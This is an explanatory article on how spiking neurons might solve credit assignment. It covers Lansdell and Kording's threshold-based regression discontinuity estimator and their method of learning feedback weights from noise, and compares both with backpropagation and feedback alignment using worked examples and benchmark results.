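# Konrad Kording and Benjamin Lansdell on how spiking neurons could learn their causal effects and solve credit assignment

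## The problem: how a neuron could know what it contributed

Benjamin Lansdell and Konrad Kording, while both at the University of Pennsylvania, made two proposals about how a brain could solve the credit assignment problem, which is to work out how much each neuron or connection contributed to a good or bad outcome, and so how it should change. Lansdell and Kording (2018), in *Spiking allows neurons to estimate their causal effect*, argued that a neuron can use its own firing threshold to estimate how its spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal, affect reward. They published the full version as *Neural spiking for causal inference and learning* (2023). Lansdell, Prakash and Kording (2019), in *Learning to Solve the Credit Assignment Problem*, proposed that a network can use noise in its own activity to learn the feedback connections that carry error signals to its earlier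 layers. Guerguiev, Kording and Richards (2020), in *Spike-Based Causal Inference for Weight Alignment*, then applied the threshold idea to feedback connections.

Here, a neuron "knows" what it contributed if some quantity inside the cell tracks how its activity affects the outcome, so that its synapses can change accordingly.

### Backpropagation and the weight transport problem

A small artificial network shows why this is hard. Its input is a list of numbers **x**. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, so the hidden activities are **h** = W₀**x**. Each output unit computes a weighted sum of the hidden activities, so the output is **y** = W**h**. The entries of W₀ and W are the weights, which represent synaptic strengths. Practical networks also pass each sum through a nonlinear function, which adds a factor to the formulas below but doesn't change the argument. Lillicrap,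 Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, studied a network of this kind with 30 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs.

Suppose the output should have been **y***. The error is **e** = **y*** − **y**, and the loss is half the sum of the squared entries of **e**, a single number that measures how badly the network did. A reward is the loss with its sign reversed. The gradient of the loss contains one slope for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Learning by gradient descent means repeatedly moving every weight a small step against its slope.

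For the output weights the slopes are easy to find. The weight from hidden unit j to output unit k should change in proportion to eₖhⱼ, the error at one end of the connection times the activity at the other. A hidden unit has no target of its own, and its activity affects every output it connects to. Raising hⱼ slightly lowers the loss at the rate

δⱼ = Σₖ Wₖⱼ eₖ

and the weight from input i to hidden unit j should change in proportion to δⱼxᵢ. Take a hidden unit that drives two outputs with weights 2 and −1, where the errors are 0.5 and 0.2. Its δ is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the unit should become more active. Had its weights been −2 and 1, the same errors would have given −0.8, and it should become less active.

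For the whole layer, the formula is **δ** = Wᵀ**e**, where Wᵀ, the transpose of W, is the same table of weights read from the outputs back to the hidden units. In a deeper network, this step repeats, with each layer's **δ** used as the error for the layer below. This is backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training artificial networks.

The problem for neuroscience is Wᵀ, which makes the correct teaching signal for a hidden neuron depend on the strengths of its synapses onto other cells. A computer looks these up in memory. In a brain, the error would have to return through separate connections. Every synapse from neuron a to neuron b would need a counterpart from b to a, and the two would have to stay equal in strength as the forward synapse changed with learning. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem in 1987. Chemical signals travel backwards along axons, but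 Lillicrap and colleagues point out that they are orders of magnitude too slow. Nobody has observed the precise match that backpropagation needs, although cortex has many reciprocal connections.

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review of learning in neural models, lists two other objections besides weight transport: a synapse has no local access to the error signal, and cortical neurons spike, so the derivative in the backpropagation formula is not well defined. Weight transport has had the most attention and is still an open issue. In *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) survey models in which different parts of a neuron hold its activity and its error. Many of these models still assume matched forward and backward weights, although von Hünerbein and colleagues think plausible mechanisms for learning the match exist.

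### Random feedback and where it fails

Lillicrap and colleagues found that a network can learn with fixed random feedback weights, a method they called feedback alignment. They replaced Wᵀ with a fixed random matrix B, so that hidden units received **δ** = B**e**. At first this signal is useless because it is roughly at right angles to the one backpropagation would send. It can help only if it lies within 90 degrees of the backpropagation signal on average.

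Feedback alignment works because the forward weights change during learning. Each update to W₀ is proportional to B**ex**ᵀ, so the hidden activities come to depend on B. The update to W depends on those activities, which brings W closer to agreement with the feedback, and B begins to act like Wᵀ. The angle between B**e** and Wᵀ**e** shrinks but never reaches zero. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, feedback alignment reached 2.1% error, against 2.4% for backpropagation.

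Feedback alignment performed badly on harder tasks. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) found that variants of it did significantly worse than backpropagation on natural images. In *Feedback alignment in deep convolutional networks*, Moskovitz, Litwin-Kumar and Abbott (2018) measured the gap in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters of weights at every position in an image. The percentages below are test errors. In the last column, each feedback weight has the same sign as the corresponding forward weight, and the feedback matrix is scaled to match the forward matrix's overall magnitude.

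| Task and network | Backpropagation | Random feedback | Sign-matched feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, shallower | 17.2 | 26.6 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 11.0 | 35.6 | 12.6 |
| ImageNet, shallower | 79.5 | 95.2 | 78.9 |
| ImageNet, deeper | 45.5 | 94.5 | 54.4 |

On CIFAR-10, adding layers improved performance with backpropagation but worsened it with random feedback. Moskovitz and colleagues traced part of this difference to alignment, which appeared only in the top layers. The size of the error signal can also drift, and the drift compounds exponentially with depth. Inaccuracy alone does not seem to explain the problem. When the researchers added noise to the true gradient until it pointed about 45 degrees off, error on ImageNet rose only from 45.5% to 46.0%. Such noise averages out over many updates, unlike a consistent error in direction.

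Narrow layers cause a related failure. Launay, Poli and Krzakala (2019), in *Principled Training of Neural Networks with Direct Feedback Alignment*, studied the direct form of the method, which sends the output error straight to each layer through that layer's own random matrix. They argue that a narrow layer has too few adjustable weights both to learn the task and to align with the feedback. To test this without restricting the information passed forward, they kept a layer at 800 neurons and blocked learning in some of them. Accuracy and alignment rose with the number of neurons left free to learn, up to about 100, and then levelled off. They suspect that convolutional layers have the same problem, because sharing weights across positions leaves few of them free. On the hundred categories of CIFAR-100, the large convolutional network VGG-16 scored 60% with backpropagation but only chance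 level (1%) with direct feedback alignment. Small convolutional networks can still do fairly well under random feedback, since even random filters extract some useful features and the final layer can learn to use them.

Later work has eased these limits slightly. In *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026) found that the weight updates under random feedback collapse into a few directions, which stops alignment from going further. On CIFAR-100, an 18-layer network trained with unmodified random feedback scored 1.4%, compared with 71.9% for backpropagation. Two changes that keep the updates varied raised the score to 46.1%, but they do not offer either change in that form as a mechanism the brain could use.

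So feedback can be rough and still work, as long as it is related to the forward weights. With fixed random feedback, that relation develops only in easy cases. Copying the signs of the forward weights nearly closes the gap with backpropagation on CIFAR-10, but the network then needs a way to send those signs to the feedback weights. The remaining option is for the feedback weights to learn.

### Learning from noise and a shared reward

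Many neuroscientists favour an approach that needs no backward wiring. Each neuron's activity varies at random, and one reward signal, perhaps carried by dopamine, reaches every cell. If a neuron was more active than usual and the reward was better than expected, its synapses change to make that activity more likely. Over many trials, the correlation between the neuron's variation and the reward gives the slope of the reward with respect to that neuron's activity. Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992 is the standard formal version.

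The estimate is right on average but very noisy, and it gets noisier as the network grows. The reward is a single number that reflects the random variation of every neuron at once. If N neurons vary independently and matter equally, each accounts for about 1/N of the resulting variation in reward, and the rest obscures its contribution. The number of trials needed for a given accuracy then grows roughly in proportion to N. When Lillicrap and colleagues ran a fast variant of this method on their small network, which had only 20 hidden units, it learned slowly, while backpropagation and feedback alignment both drove the loss quickly towards zero. Lansdell and colleagues write that methods of this family "have not been demonstrated to operate at scale."

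To correlate reward with its own private variation, the neuron also needs some record of that variation, separate from the rest of its input. This requirement is easy to overlook in a computer simulation, where the programmer supplies the noise. But a cortical neuron sums thousands of inputs, and nothing obvious marks which part of the sum is noise. The variation isn't private either, since recordings show that neurons fluctuate together even when an animal sees the same stimulus repeatedly.

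Birdsong learning seems to meet this requirement. In the zebra finch, neurons in a brain area called LMAN connect to neurons in RA, an area that drives the song. Ila Fiete, Michale Fee and Sebastian Seung proposed in 2007 that the synapses from LMAN, which they called "empiric", inject random perturbations into RA that are in effect experiments on the song. Because the perturbations arrive through dedicated synapses, an RA neuron can distinguish them from the input that produces the song. Lansdell and Kording call this account compelling and object only that it depends on a special circuit. In the talk *The neuronal credit assignment problem as causal inference*, which presents both proposals, Lansdell (2020) describes noise-based learning as well characterised only in such circuits.

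### Credit assignment as a question about causes

Lansdell and Kording start by treating credit assignment as a problem of causal inference. A neuron that was active when things went badly may have been responsible, or it may only have been active at the same time as the neuron that was.

They divide time into short windows and let Hᵢ equal 1 if neuron i spikes during a window and 0 if it does not. R is the reward at the end of the window. The causal effect of the neuron is

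βᵢ = E(R | do(Hᵢ = 1)) − E(R | do(Hᵢ = 0))

where E stands for the expected, or average, value. The do-notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. do(Hᵢ = 1) means that something from outside forces the neuron to spike, whatever its inputs were doing, and leaves the causes of everything else alone. So β is the expected reward if the neuron is made to spike, minus the expected reward if it is kept from spiking.

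A neuron in a working brain gets to see something else, the average reward when it spikes minus the average reward when it does not:

E(R | Hᵢ = 1) − E(R | Hᵢ = 0)

Lansdell and Kording call this the observed dependence. It can differ from β because of confounding, a misleading correlation between a neuron's activity and reward that arises when something influences both. For example, two neurons might share an input. A spike from neuron B adds 1 to the reward, and neuron A has no effect. B spikes in 90% of the windows in which A spikes and in 10% of the others. A's observed dependence is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although its β is zero. More trials do not correct this error, because they only make the estimate of the observed dependence more precise.

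REINFORCE can be seen as a randomised experiment. Each neuron's private noise acts like the coin toss that assigns patients to a drug or a placebo, and noise shared between neurons confounds the experiment. Lansdell and Kording say that nobody had previously recognised credit assignment as a causal problem. That is slightly overstated, since the birdsong model already treated one set of synapses as an experimenter. But framing the problem explicitly as causal lets researchers use methods that economists and statisticians developed for cases where they cannot randomise.

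It also suits spiking neurons. A spike is all-or-nothing, so it has no slope, but one can still compare the reward when the neuron spikes with the reward when it doesn't. Lansdell and Kording show that, under certain assumptions, β approximates the gradient of reward with respect to the neuron's output, up to a constant. They assume that reward arrives promptly. Neither proposal addresses temporal credit assignment, which means working out which past moment deserves credit for a delayed outcome.

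The threshold method removes the need for a separate record of random perturbations by comparing windows in which a neuron's input only just made it spike with windows in which the input fell just short. It does not address scale, and Lansdell and Kording expect it to be significantly slower than backpropagation, much as REINFORCE is. Learned feedback addresses both scale and weight transport. Noise and a shared reward train the feedback weights, which then deliver a specific error signal to each neuron, so slow learning from noise and reward no longer has to train the whole network by itself. This still depends on neurons measuring their own perturbations, and Lansdell and colleagues mention the threshold method as one possible way to avoid that.

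## A neuron's firing threshold as a natural experiment

Lansdell and Kording first posted the threshold method in January 2018 and published the final version in April 2023. They based it on regression discontinuity design, which economists use to estimate the effect of a policy that applies only above some cutoff. A neuron has a similar cutoff, because it spikes only when its input pushes it past a threshold.

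### Effects at a cutoff

Suppose a school admits every applicant who scores at least 70 on an entrance exam. The students it admits will probably do better in later life than those it rejects, but they were stronger students to begin with, so we can learn little about the school's effect by comparing them. Applicants who scored 70 and applicants who scored 69 are nearly alike, but only the first group got in. If these two groups' later results differ sharply, the school is the likely cause.

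Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced this design in 1960, according to the review *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021). It needs a score, a cutoff and a treatment that switches on at the cutoff, as Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik explain in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019). It also needs continuity, which means that the average results applicants would get with and without a place at the school must both change smoothly with the exam score around 70. Any jump in results at 70 is then the effect of admission on applicants at the cutoff. If applicants could control exactly which side of 70 they landed on, the two groups might differ in other ways and the comparison would fail.

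*The Elite Illusion* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and Pathak, 2014) used the design to study selective public schools in Boston and New York. Applicants who barely got in moved to schools with much higher-scoring classmates, but this had little effect on their own test scores or the quality of the colleges they went to.

### From exam scores to input drive

Lansdell and Kording worked with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a standard simplified model. The neuron's membrane voltage v adds up its inputs and leaks away over time:

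dv/dt = −g·v + Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ + ηⱼ)

Here g sets the speed of the leak, xⱼ is the signal arriving at synapse j, wⱼ is the strength of that synapse and ηⱼ is noise. When v reaches the threshold θ, the neuron spikes and v drops to a reset value.

Voltage is a poor choice of score because it resets after a spike, and then no longer shows whether the input barely reached the threshold, θ, or went far past it. So Lansdell and Kording use the input drive, u, which follows the same equation as the voltage, v, but doesn't reset after a spike. They divide time into 50-millisecond windows and set u equal to v at the start of each one. The score for the window is Z, the highest value that u reaches. Until the first spike, u and v are identical, so the neuron spikes during the window if and only if Z reaches θ.

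The spiking discontinuity estimator compares the average reward R in windows where the neuron only just spiked with the average in windows where it nearly did:

E(R | θ ≤ Z < θ + p) − E(R | θ − p < Z < θ)

The number p sets how close to the threshold a window must be to count. As p shrinks towards zero, the estimate approaches the jump in expected reward at the threshold. Lansdell, Triantafillou and Kording (2019) explain in *Optimizing policies with thresholds in neuroscience* that inputs just above and just below the threshold are almost identical, so the spike itself must account for any average difference in outcome. Other neurons may well be more active when this neuron's drive is high, but their activity should rise gradually with its drive rather than jump at its threshold.

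An invented example shows the effect of p. A spike from neuron A adds 1 to the reward and a spike from neuron B adds 4. The two share inputs, so B spikes in 80% of the windows in which A spikes and in 20% of the others. A's observed dependence, the plain difference in average reward between windows with and without a spike, is

1 + 4 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 3.4

which is more than three times A's true effect. Now keep only the windows within p of A's threshold, and suppose that B spikes in 52% of those just above it and 48% of those just below. The estimate falls to 1 + 4 × (0.52 − 0.48) = 1.16. With p halved, the figures for B might be 51% and 49%, which gives 1.08. In the limit the estimate is 1.

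A narrower window leaves fewer cases to average. B's contribution is 4 about half the time and 0 the rest, which makes the reward very noisy for A. With 100 cases on each side of the threshold, the random error in the estimate is typically about 0.28, larger than the bias of 0.16. Halving p leaves 50 on each side, so the bias drops to 0.08 but the random error rises to 0.4, and the estimate is worse overall. With 10,000 on each side, the random error is only about 0.03, and a narrower window would be better. Economists face the same tradeoff between bias and variance when they choose how many applicants around a cutoff to include.

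Fitting a sloping line on each side of the threshold allows a wider window. Lansdell and Kording write this version as

R = γ + βH + [α₁H + α₀(1 − H)](Z − θ)

where H is 1 if the neuron spiked and 0 if it did not, γ is the expected reward just below the threshold, and α₁ and α₀ are the slopes above and below it. β is the gap between the two lines where they meet the threshold. In the example, suppose B's chance of spiking rises steadily from 46% at the bottom of the window to 54% at the top. The lines then reach the threshold at rewards of 3 and 2, and the estimate is exactly 1 with no need to shrink p. Cattaneo and colleagues recommend straight-line fits over simple averages for the same reason, though fitting slopes makes the estimate more variable for any given window.

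### The learning rule

A neuron can't store thousands of past windows and fit lines to them, so Lansdell and Kording turn the estimator into a rule that makes a small correction after each window. In the simpler version, without slopes, the cell holds two quantities: an estimate of γ and an estimate of β. At the end of each window:

1. If Z was more than p away from the threshold, neither estimate changes.
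2. If the neuron nearly spiked, γ moves towards the reward: Δγ = −η(γ − R), where η is a small learning rate.
3. If the neuron only just spiked, the predicted reward is γ + β, and β changes to reduce the error: Δβ = −η(γ + β − R).
4. Whatever Z was, each synaptic weight changes in proportion to β × ∂E(H)/∂w.

In the last step, ∂E(H)/∂w is how much a slightly stronger synapse would raise the neuron's chance of spiking. If β is positive, spikes increase the reward, so the rule strengthens the synapses that make the neuron spike. If β is negative, the rule weakens them.

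In the invented example, suppose A's estimates are γ = 2 and β = 0.5, with η = 0.1. A only just spikes, B spikes too, and the reward is 5. The prediction was 2.5, so β rises by 0.25 to 0.75. The next time A only just spikes, B is silent and the reward is 1. The prediction was 2.75, so β falls to 0.575. Single windows change the estimate a lot, mostly because of B, and it takes many windows to bring the estimate close to 1.

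The weight update uses β, the effect of a whole spike, in place of a slope. To justify this, Lansdell and Kording consider the neuron's synaptic output, which jumps at each spike and then decays over about 20 milliseconds. They assume that a spike simply shifts the output at the end of the window by a fixed average amount. β then equals that amount times the average change in reward per unit of output, which is the slope measured over a finite step. In simulated spike trains, the output did shift this way, by an amount that didn't depend on the firing rate or on correlations between neurons.

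Apart from the reward, the rule uses only quantities at the synapse or inside the receiving cell. But the simulations calculated the factor ∂E(H)/∂w from a formula for the firing rate of a noisy integrate-and-fire neuron, and a real cell would need a workable substitute for that formula.

### Simulations

Lansdell and Kording began with two neurons that received the same constant current. Each also received noise, part private and part shared, in a balance set by a correlation coefficient c. The reward depended on both neurons' output. The true causal effects had no convenient formula, so the researchers measured them in separate simulations without shared noise, where the observed dependence is unbiased.

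The estimator behaved much as it does in the invented example. It reproduced the biased observed dependence when p was large and came close to the true effect when p was small. The straight-line version stayed accurate over wider windows and at higher correlations. Across a range of synaptic weights, the estimator was less biased than the observed dependence, and it worked best when firing was infrequent and irregular. This limits the method, because a neuron that almost always or almost never spikes gets few inputs near the threshold to learn from.

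When the two neurons used the threshold rule, their estimates of β settled within about 10 seconds of simulated time, or 200 windows. With almost no shared noise (c = 0.01), learning from the observed dependence worked better, moving the weights fairly directly towards the best values. Under the threshold rule, the weights wandered until the estimates settled. At c = 0.5, learning from the observed dependence was slow or failed, while the threshold rule still succeeded.

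Wider networks gave similar results. Lansdell and Kording simulated a single layer of up to 1,000 neurons, each with a different effect on the outcome, and ran ten simulations for each combination of width and correlation. The table compares the two estimators.

| Measure | Observed dependence | Spiking discontinuity estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Error at low correlation | Lower | Higher |
| Error as correlation rises | Varies over three orders of magnitude | Roughly constant until c = 0.99 |
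| Error as the layer widens | Grows about linearly | Grows about linearly |
| Alignment with the true effects | Good only in small networks with low correlation | Good except at extreme correlation or 1,000 neurons |

Alignment here is the angle between the list of estimated effects and the list of true ones. An angle well below 90 degrees means changing the neurons' activity in line with the estimates would improve the reward, even if the individual estimates are rough. By this measure the threshold method has a clear advantage over most of the range, but it was already failing at 1,000 neurons, which is a small population compared with a brain.

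The failure at extreme correlation probably comes from the continuity requirement. All the neurons in this layer had the same input weights, so when c is close to 1 their drives are almost identical and they cross their thresholds together. The activity of the others then changes abruptly at almost the same point as the neuron's own spike, and only an extremely narrow window could separate the two changes. An economist estimating the effect of admission would have the same problem if a scholarship started at the same exam score.

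In a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons each, the estimator recovered the effects of first-layer neurons on the reward despite correlated input, while the observed dependence was far from the true effects. The wide and deep simulations tested only how well neurons could estimate their effects, without training the networks. Lansdell presented one larger learning example in a 2020 talk, in which the reward required a single neuron to fire at a different rate from the rest of its population. The threshold rule found that neuron faster than the alternative, and noise correlations did not slow it down.

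A supplementary experiment applied the idea to another kind of learning. Researchers who train spiking networks with gradients often replace the undefined slope of a spike with an artificial one that is non-zero only near the threshold. Lansdell and Kording trained a network this way to report, after a delay, whether two successive binary inputs differed. They varied the width of the non-zero region and found that a narrower one made learning more efficient when noise was highly correlated.

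### What the estimate leaves out

A discontinuity gives the effect only at the cutoff. Rokkanen (2015), in *Latent Factor Extrapolation in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, notes that estimating effects for applicants far from an admission cutoff requires stronger assumptions. With such assumptions, he estimated that Boston's selective schools raised achievement more for applicants with weaker English and maths, a difference that an estimate at the cutoff would have missed.

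Lansdell and Kording define β as an average over all the inputs a neuron receives, but their estimator measures it only for inputs that bring the neuron near its threshold. The two can differ, for example if a spike helps when the drive is moderate but does harm when it is strong. This matters less for learning than it would for school policy, because a small change in a synapse can change whether the neuron spikes only in windows where it was already close to the threshold. The weight update therefore needs the effect near the threshold. This argument is weaker when a neuron spikes several times per window, because stronger synapses can then add a third or fourth spike, while H records only whether there was at least one.

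A bigger difficulty is that the rule stores one β per neuron, while the effect of a spike usually depends on the stimulus. More activity may improve an output that is too low but worsens one that is too high. Lansdell and Kording define the causal effect separately for each stimulus, and their main simulations used a constant underlying input, so the problem did not arise. With many stimuli, a neuron would learn the average of its effects, which could be close to zero even if the neuron mattered for each one. An error signal that varies with the stimulus would avoid this.

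Lansdell and Kording also simplify the continuously changing network by reducing each window to a few variables, including average input, maximum drive and final reward, and treating successive windows as independent draws from one distribution. The theory assumes that these variables form a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which forcing one variable to take a value cuts its links to its own causes and leaves the rest of the diagram intact. This assumption is plausible for a forced spike, but they do not prove it in general. They call it strong and say that more rigorous results are needed.

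The rule also needs prompt reward, which in the simulations arrived at the end of each 50-millisecond window. With a longer delay, a neuron would go through many other windows before the reward arrived and would come close to its threshold in some of them too. The rule provides no way to identify which window affected the reward.

Lansdell and Kording say that the rule is not much faster than REINFORCE and that its advantage is being "more robust to the structure of noise". The rule still needs variation in the neuron's input, so that the input sometimes just reaches the threshold and sometimes just misses it. But neurons can share that variation, so the rule could work in circuits that lack a dedicated noise source like the birdsong system's.

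### Physiology and a proposed test

If neurons learn this way, an input that brings a cell close to its threshold should change its synapses even when the cell does not spike. Lansdell and Kording cite experiments that found this. Fino, Deniau and Venance (2009) report one in *Brief Subthreshold Events Can Act as Hebbian Signals for Long-Term Plasticity*. They recorded from neurons in slices of rat striatum, raising a cell's voltage for 30 milliseconds, but not enough to make it spike, and stimulating the incoming cortical fibres at nearly the same time. After 100 such pairings, the synapses showed lasting changes in 81% of cases. Some weakened by about 37% and others strengthened by about a third.

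This supports only part of the proposal. The direction of the change depended partly on timing and on how excitable the cell was, and the experiment involved no reward. Fino and colleagues also found no relation between the size of the voltage rise and the size of the synaptic change, although the rises ranged from about 18 to 38 millivolts. The threshold rule would predict larger changes close to the threshold.

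Reward must also have opposite effects depending on whether the neuron spiked. A high reward after a near miss raises γ, the baseline, while a high reward after a marginal spike raises β. Lansdell and Kording cite evidence from visual cortex that the balance between chemical signals acting on adrenergic and muscarinic receptors can alter both the size and the sign of synaptic change. They know of no work on how such signals interact with closeness to threshold.

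The threshold rule conflicts most clearly with existing models when input is strong. Under the rule, the estimate should not change when the drive goes far past the threshold. But in a widely used model by Claudia Clopath and colleagues, whose equations appear in *Event-Based Update of Synapses in Voltage-Based Learning Rules*, a synapse strengthens more as voltage rises above a set level. Similarly, in the simulations in *A unifying theory of synaptic long-term plasticity based on a sparse distribution*, synapses do not change near the resting voltage, weaken at moderate voltages and strengthen at high ones, in line with earlier experiments.

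Lansdell and Kording respond with a one-sided version of their estimator, which uses near misses below the threshold and every spike above it, however strong the input. This version did worse than the original when it used simple averages, but about as well when it used sloping lines, because the line above the threshold accounts for the effect of stronger drive. The one-sided version removes the need for plasticity to stop at high drive, but fitting the line still requires a signal inside the cell for how far the drive exceeded the threshold. Lansdell and Kording suggest that calcium concentration might serve as an approximate signal. A threshold that shifts with recent activity, as it does in cortical neurons, seems to be less of a problem, since the rule needs only the distance to the current threshold and their supplementary network included such neurons.

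The published evidence for the rule comes entirely from simulations, but Lansdell proposed an experiment to test it in his 2020 talk. An experimenter would deliver a reward whenever a chosen neuron spiked within a fixed time window, and identify stimuli that bring the neuron close to its threshold. The neuron would then receive a set of stimuli with either many or few of these near-threshold stimuli, with the overall firing rate the same in both cases. The threshold rule predicts larger synaptic changes when there are more near-threshold stimuli. A rule that depends only on firing rate predicts no difference, and one in which strengthening grows with voltage might well predict the opposite.

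## Learning the feedback connections from noise

A neuron that follows the threshold rule uses the same estimate of its effect for every stimulus. The second proposal, which Lansdell and colleagues presented in final form at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020, gives each neuron an error signal that changes with each example. It uses noise and reward only to train the feedback connections, which then guide learning in the forward ones.

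Such feedback would not have to be exact. Besides fixed random feedback, networks can learn from synthetic gradients, which approximate the gradient that backpropagation would supply. Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced these in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (2016). In their method, each layer has a function that learns to predict the gradient from the layer's own activity, so the layer can change its weights without waiting for an error to travel back. The function is trained to match either the true gradient or the next layer's prediction carried back one step. Both targets depend on the forward weights, which brings back the weight transport problem. Lansdell and colleagues replace these targets with estimates that come from noise.

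### The algorithm

Take a network with one hidden layer, forward weights W from the hidden units to the outputs, and feedback weights B running the other way. Lansdell and colleagues define the error **e** as output minus target, the reverse of the earlier convention. With that sign, Wᵀ**e** is the slope of the loss for each hidden unit, or how fast the loss rises as the unit's activity rises. Learning repeats five steps:

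1. The network processes an input without noise, which gives the error **e** and a clean loss L.
2. It processes the same input again with noise. Each unit j has cξⱼ added to its activity, where ξⱼ is a random draw with mean 0 and variance 1, and c is the noise size. The loss is now L̃.
3. Each hidden unit estimates its slope as (L̃ − L) × ξⱼ / c.
4. B changes slightly to bring B**e** closer to these estimates. Over many examples, this minimises the average squared difference between them.
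5. W and the earlier weights change as they would under backpropagation, but with B in place of Wᵀ and with the activities from the clean pass.

Step 3 is called node perturbation, and it is the same as REINFORCE when the noise follows a bell curve. Suppose the true slopes of two units are 3 and 5, and the noise size is 0.1. If the first unit draws +1 and the second −1, the loss changes by 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the first unit's estimate is −0.2 × 1 / 0.1 = −2. If both draw +1, the loss rises by 0.8 and the estimate is 8. The other two combinations of draws also give −2 and 8. Each estimate is far from the first unit's true slope of 3, but their average is exactly 3.

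The general argument is short. Write sₖ for the slope of unit k. When the noise is small, the change in loss is roughly c times the sum of all the sₖξₖ, so unit j's estimate is

sⱼξⱼ² + Σₖ≠ⱼ sₖξₖξⱼ

On average ξⱼ² is 1, and ξₖξⱼ is 0 if the two units' noise is independent, so the estimate averages to sⱼ. If the two units in the example always drew the same value, every trial would give the first unit an estimate of 8, and averaging would not correct it. Lansdell and colleagues assume independent noise, so correlated noise could still cause the confounding that the threshold rule was designed to avoid.

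The second term also makes node perturbation scale badly. With a hundred units like the second one, the first unit's estimate still averages 3, but the estimate from a single trial is typically off by about 50. Getting within about 1 of the true slope would take about 2,500 trials on the same input, and the slope would be different for the next input.

Fitting B helps because the weights that link errors to slopes stay nearly the same from one input to the next. For the hidden unit with forward weights of 2 and −1, output errors of 0.5 and 0.2 give a slope of 0.8, while errors of 0.1 and −0.4 give a slope of 0.6. The noisy estimates on those two trials might be −40 and 65, which are useless by themselves. But the unit fits the same two feedback weights to all the examples, and as examples accumulate, the best fit approaches 2 and −1. The unit can then get roughly the right slope for a new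 input directly from the output errors.

Noise still limits how fast this happens, because each estimate is as unreliable as it would be in a network trained by noise alone. B also has to keep up with W, which changes throughout learning. In their first classification experiment, Lansdell and colleagues updated B 1,000 times before they began training the forward weights.

### What the theorems cover

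Lansdell and colleagues prove two theorems about when B converges to Wᵀ. The first allows nonlinear units but covers only feedback from the outputs to the last hidden layer, which is all the feedback in a network with one hidden layer. The second covers every layer of a deep network, but only if the units are linear. If the feedback instead runs directly from the output to each layer of a deep linear network, each feedback matrix converges to the combined effect of the forward matrices between that layer and the output.

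Both theorems assume that W is fixed, the number of examples grows without limit, and the noise size tends to zero. The first proof treats step 4 as ordinary regression. Each noisy estimate equals the true slope plus a random error unrelated to **e**, plus a bias that shrinks in proportion to c. More examples average out the random error, and smaller noise removes the bias. The second proof works down from the output. Once the top feedback matrix is correct, the layer below receives the correct errors, and the same argument applies there.

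These conditions leave out most networks of practical interest. A deep linear network can compute only what a single weight matrix can. The theorems also require a smooth loss, which excludes rectified linear units, which are common and have a kink in their output at zero. Lansdell and colleagues think an extension to deep nonlinear networks may be possible, but their proof method does not carry over directly. For the case where B and W change together, they cite earlier work on synthetic gradients, including *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces*, in which Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues (2017) proved convergence for linear and deep linear models.

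One simulation tested a case slightly beyond the theorems, a nonlinear network with two hidden layers and W held fixed. The method recovered the second hidden layer's matrix to within 0.8%, but the first's much less accurately. The resulting error signals still pointed almost exactly along the true gradient in both layers, probably because the errors reaching a layer vary in only some directions, and the matrix mainly needs to be accurate in those.

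### Tests on small benchmarks

The first learning experiment trained a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 50 and 20 units, and 10 outputs on MNIST digits. Learned feedback reached close to 3% test error, about the same as backpropagation and better than feedback alignment. Lansdell and colleagues used the same learning rate for all three methods without tuning it for each, and they do not rank the methods by this result. Fixed random feedback can also solve MNIST, so the test errors are less useful than the finding that, compared with feedback alignment, B matched W more closely and the error signals were much closer to the true gradient. The smallest noise did not always give the best match, perhaps because B must also adapt quickly as W changes.

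The second experiment used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, which had to pass each MNIST image through a layer of only two units (784-200-2-200-784). A layer this narrow can't align with fixed feedback, but learning can adjust the feedback weights B instead. Under feedback alignment, which keeps B fixed, the two-unit layer did not separate the digits at all and the output images were scrambled, while with learned feedback the layer separated the digits clearly.

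The table gives the mean loss, where lower is better. ADAM is a widely used form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, plain gradient descent | 609.8 | 536.8 |
| Backpropagation, ADAM | 533.3 | 522.3 |
| Feedback alignment | 759.1 | 768.2 |
| Feedback learned from exact gradients | 521.6 | – |
| Feedback learned from noise | – | 515.3 |

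Learned feedback beat backpropagation even though B is trained to approximate a gradient that backpropagation computes exactly, so its advantage can't come from more accurate credit assignment. To find the source, Lansdell and colleagues added noise to the other methods and removed it from their own. Adding noise to the units' activity cut the loss of plain backpropagation from 609.8 to 536.8. Feedback trained on exact gradients, without noise, reached a loss of 521.6. Noise and approximate feedback therefore each helped separately, probably by keeping the network from fitting its training images too closely. Noise did not improve feedback alignment, however, so the large gap between fixed and learned feedback does reflect better error signals.

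The lead over backpropagation is also less secure than it looks. The researchers chose the noise level that worked best for their own method and used the same level for backpropagation. Even so, ADAM with noise came within 7 points of learned feedback, whose average had a standard error of 4.1.

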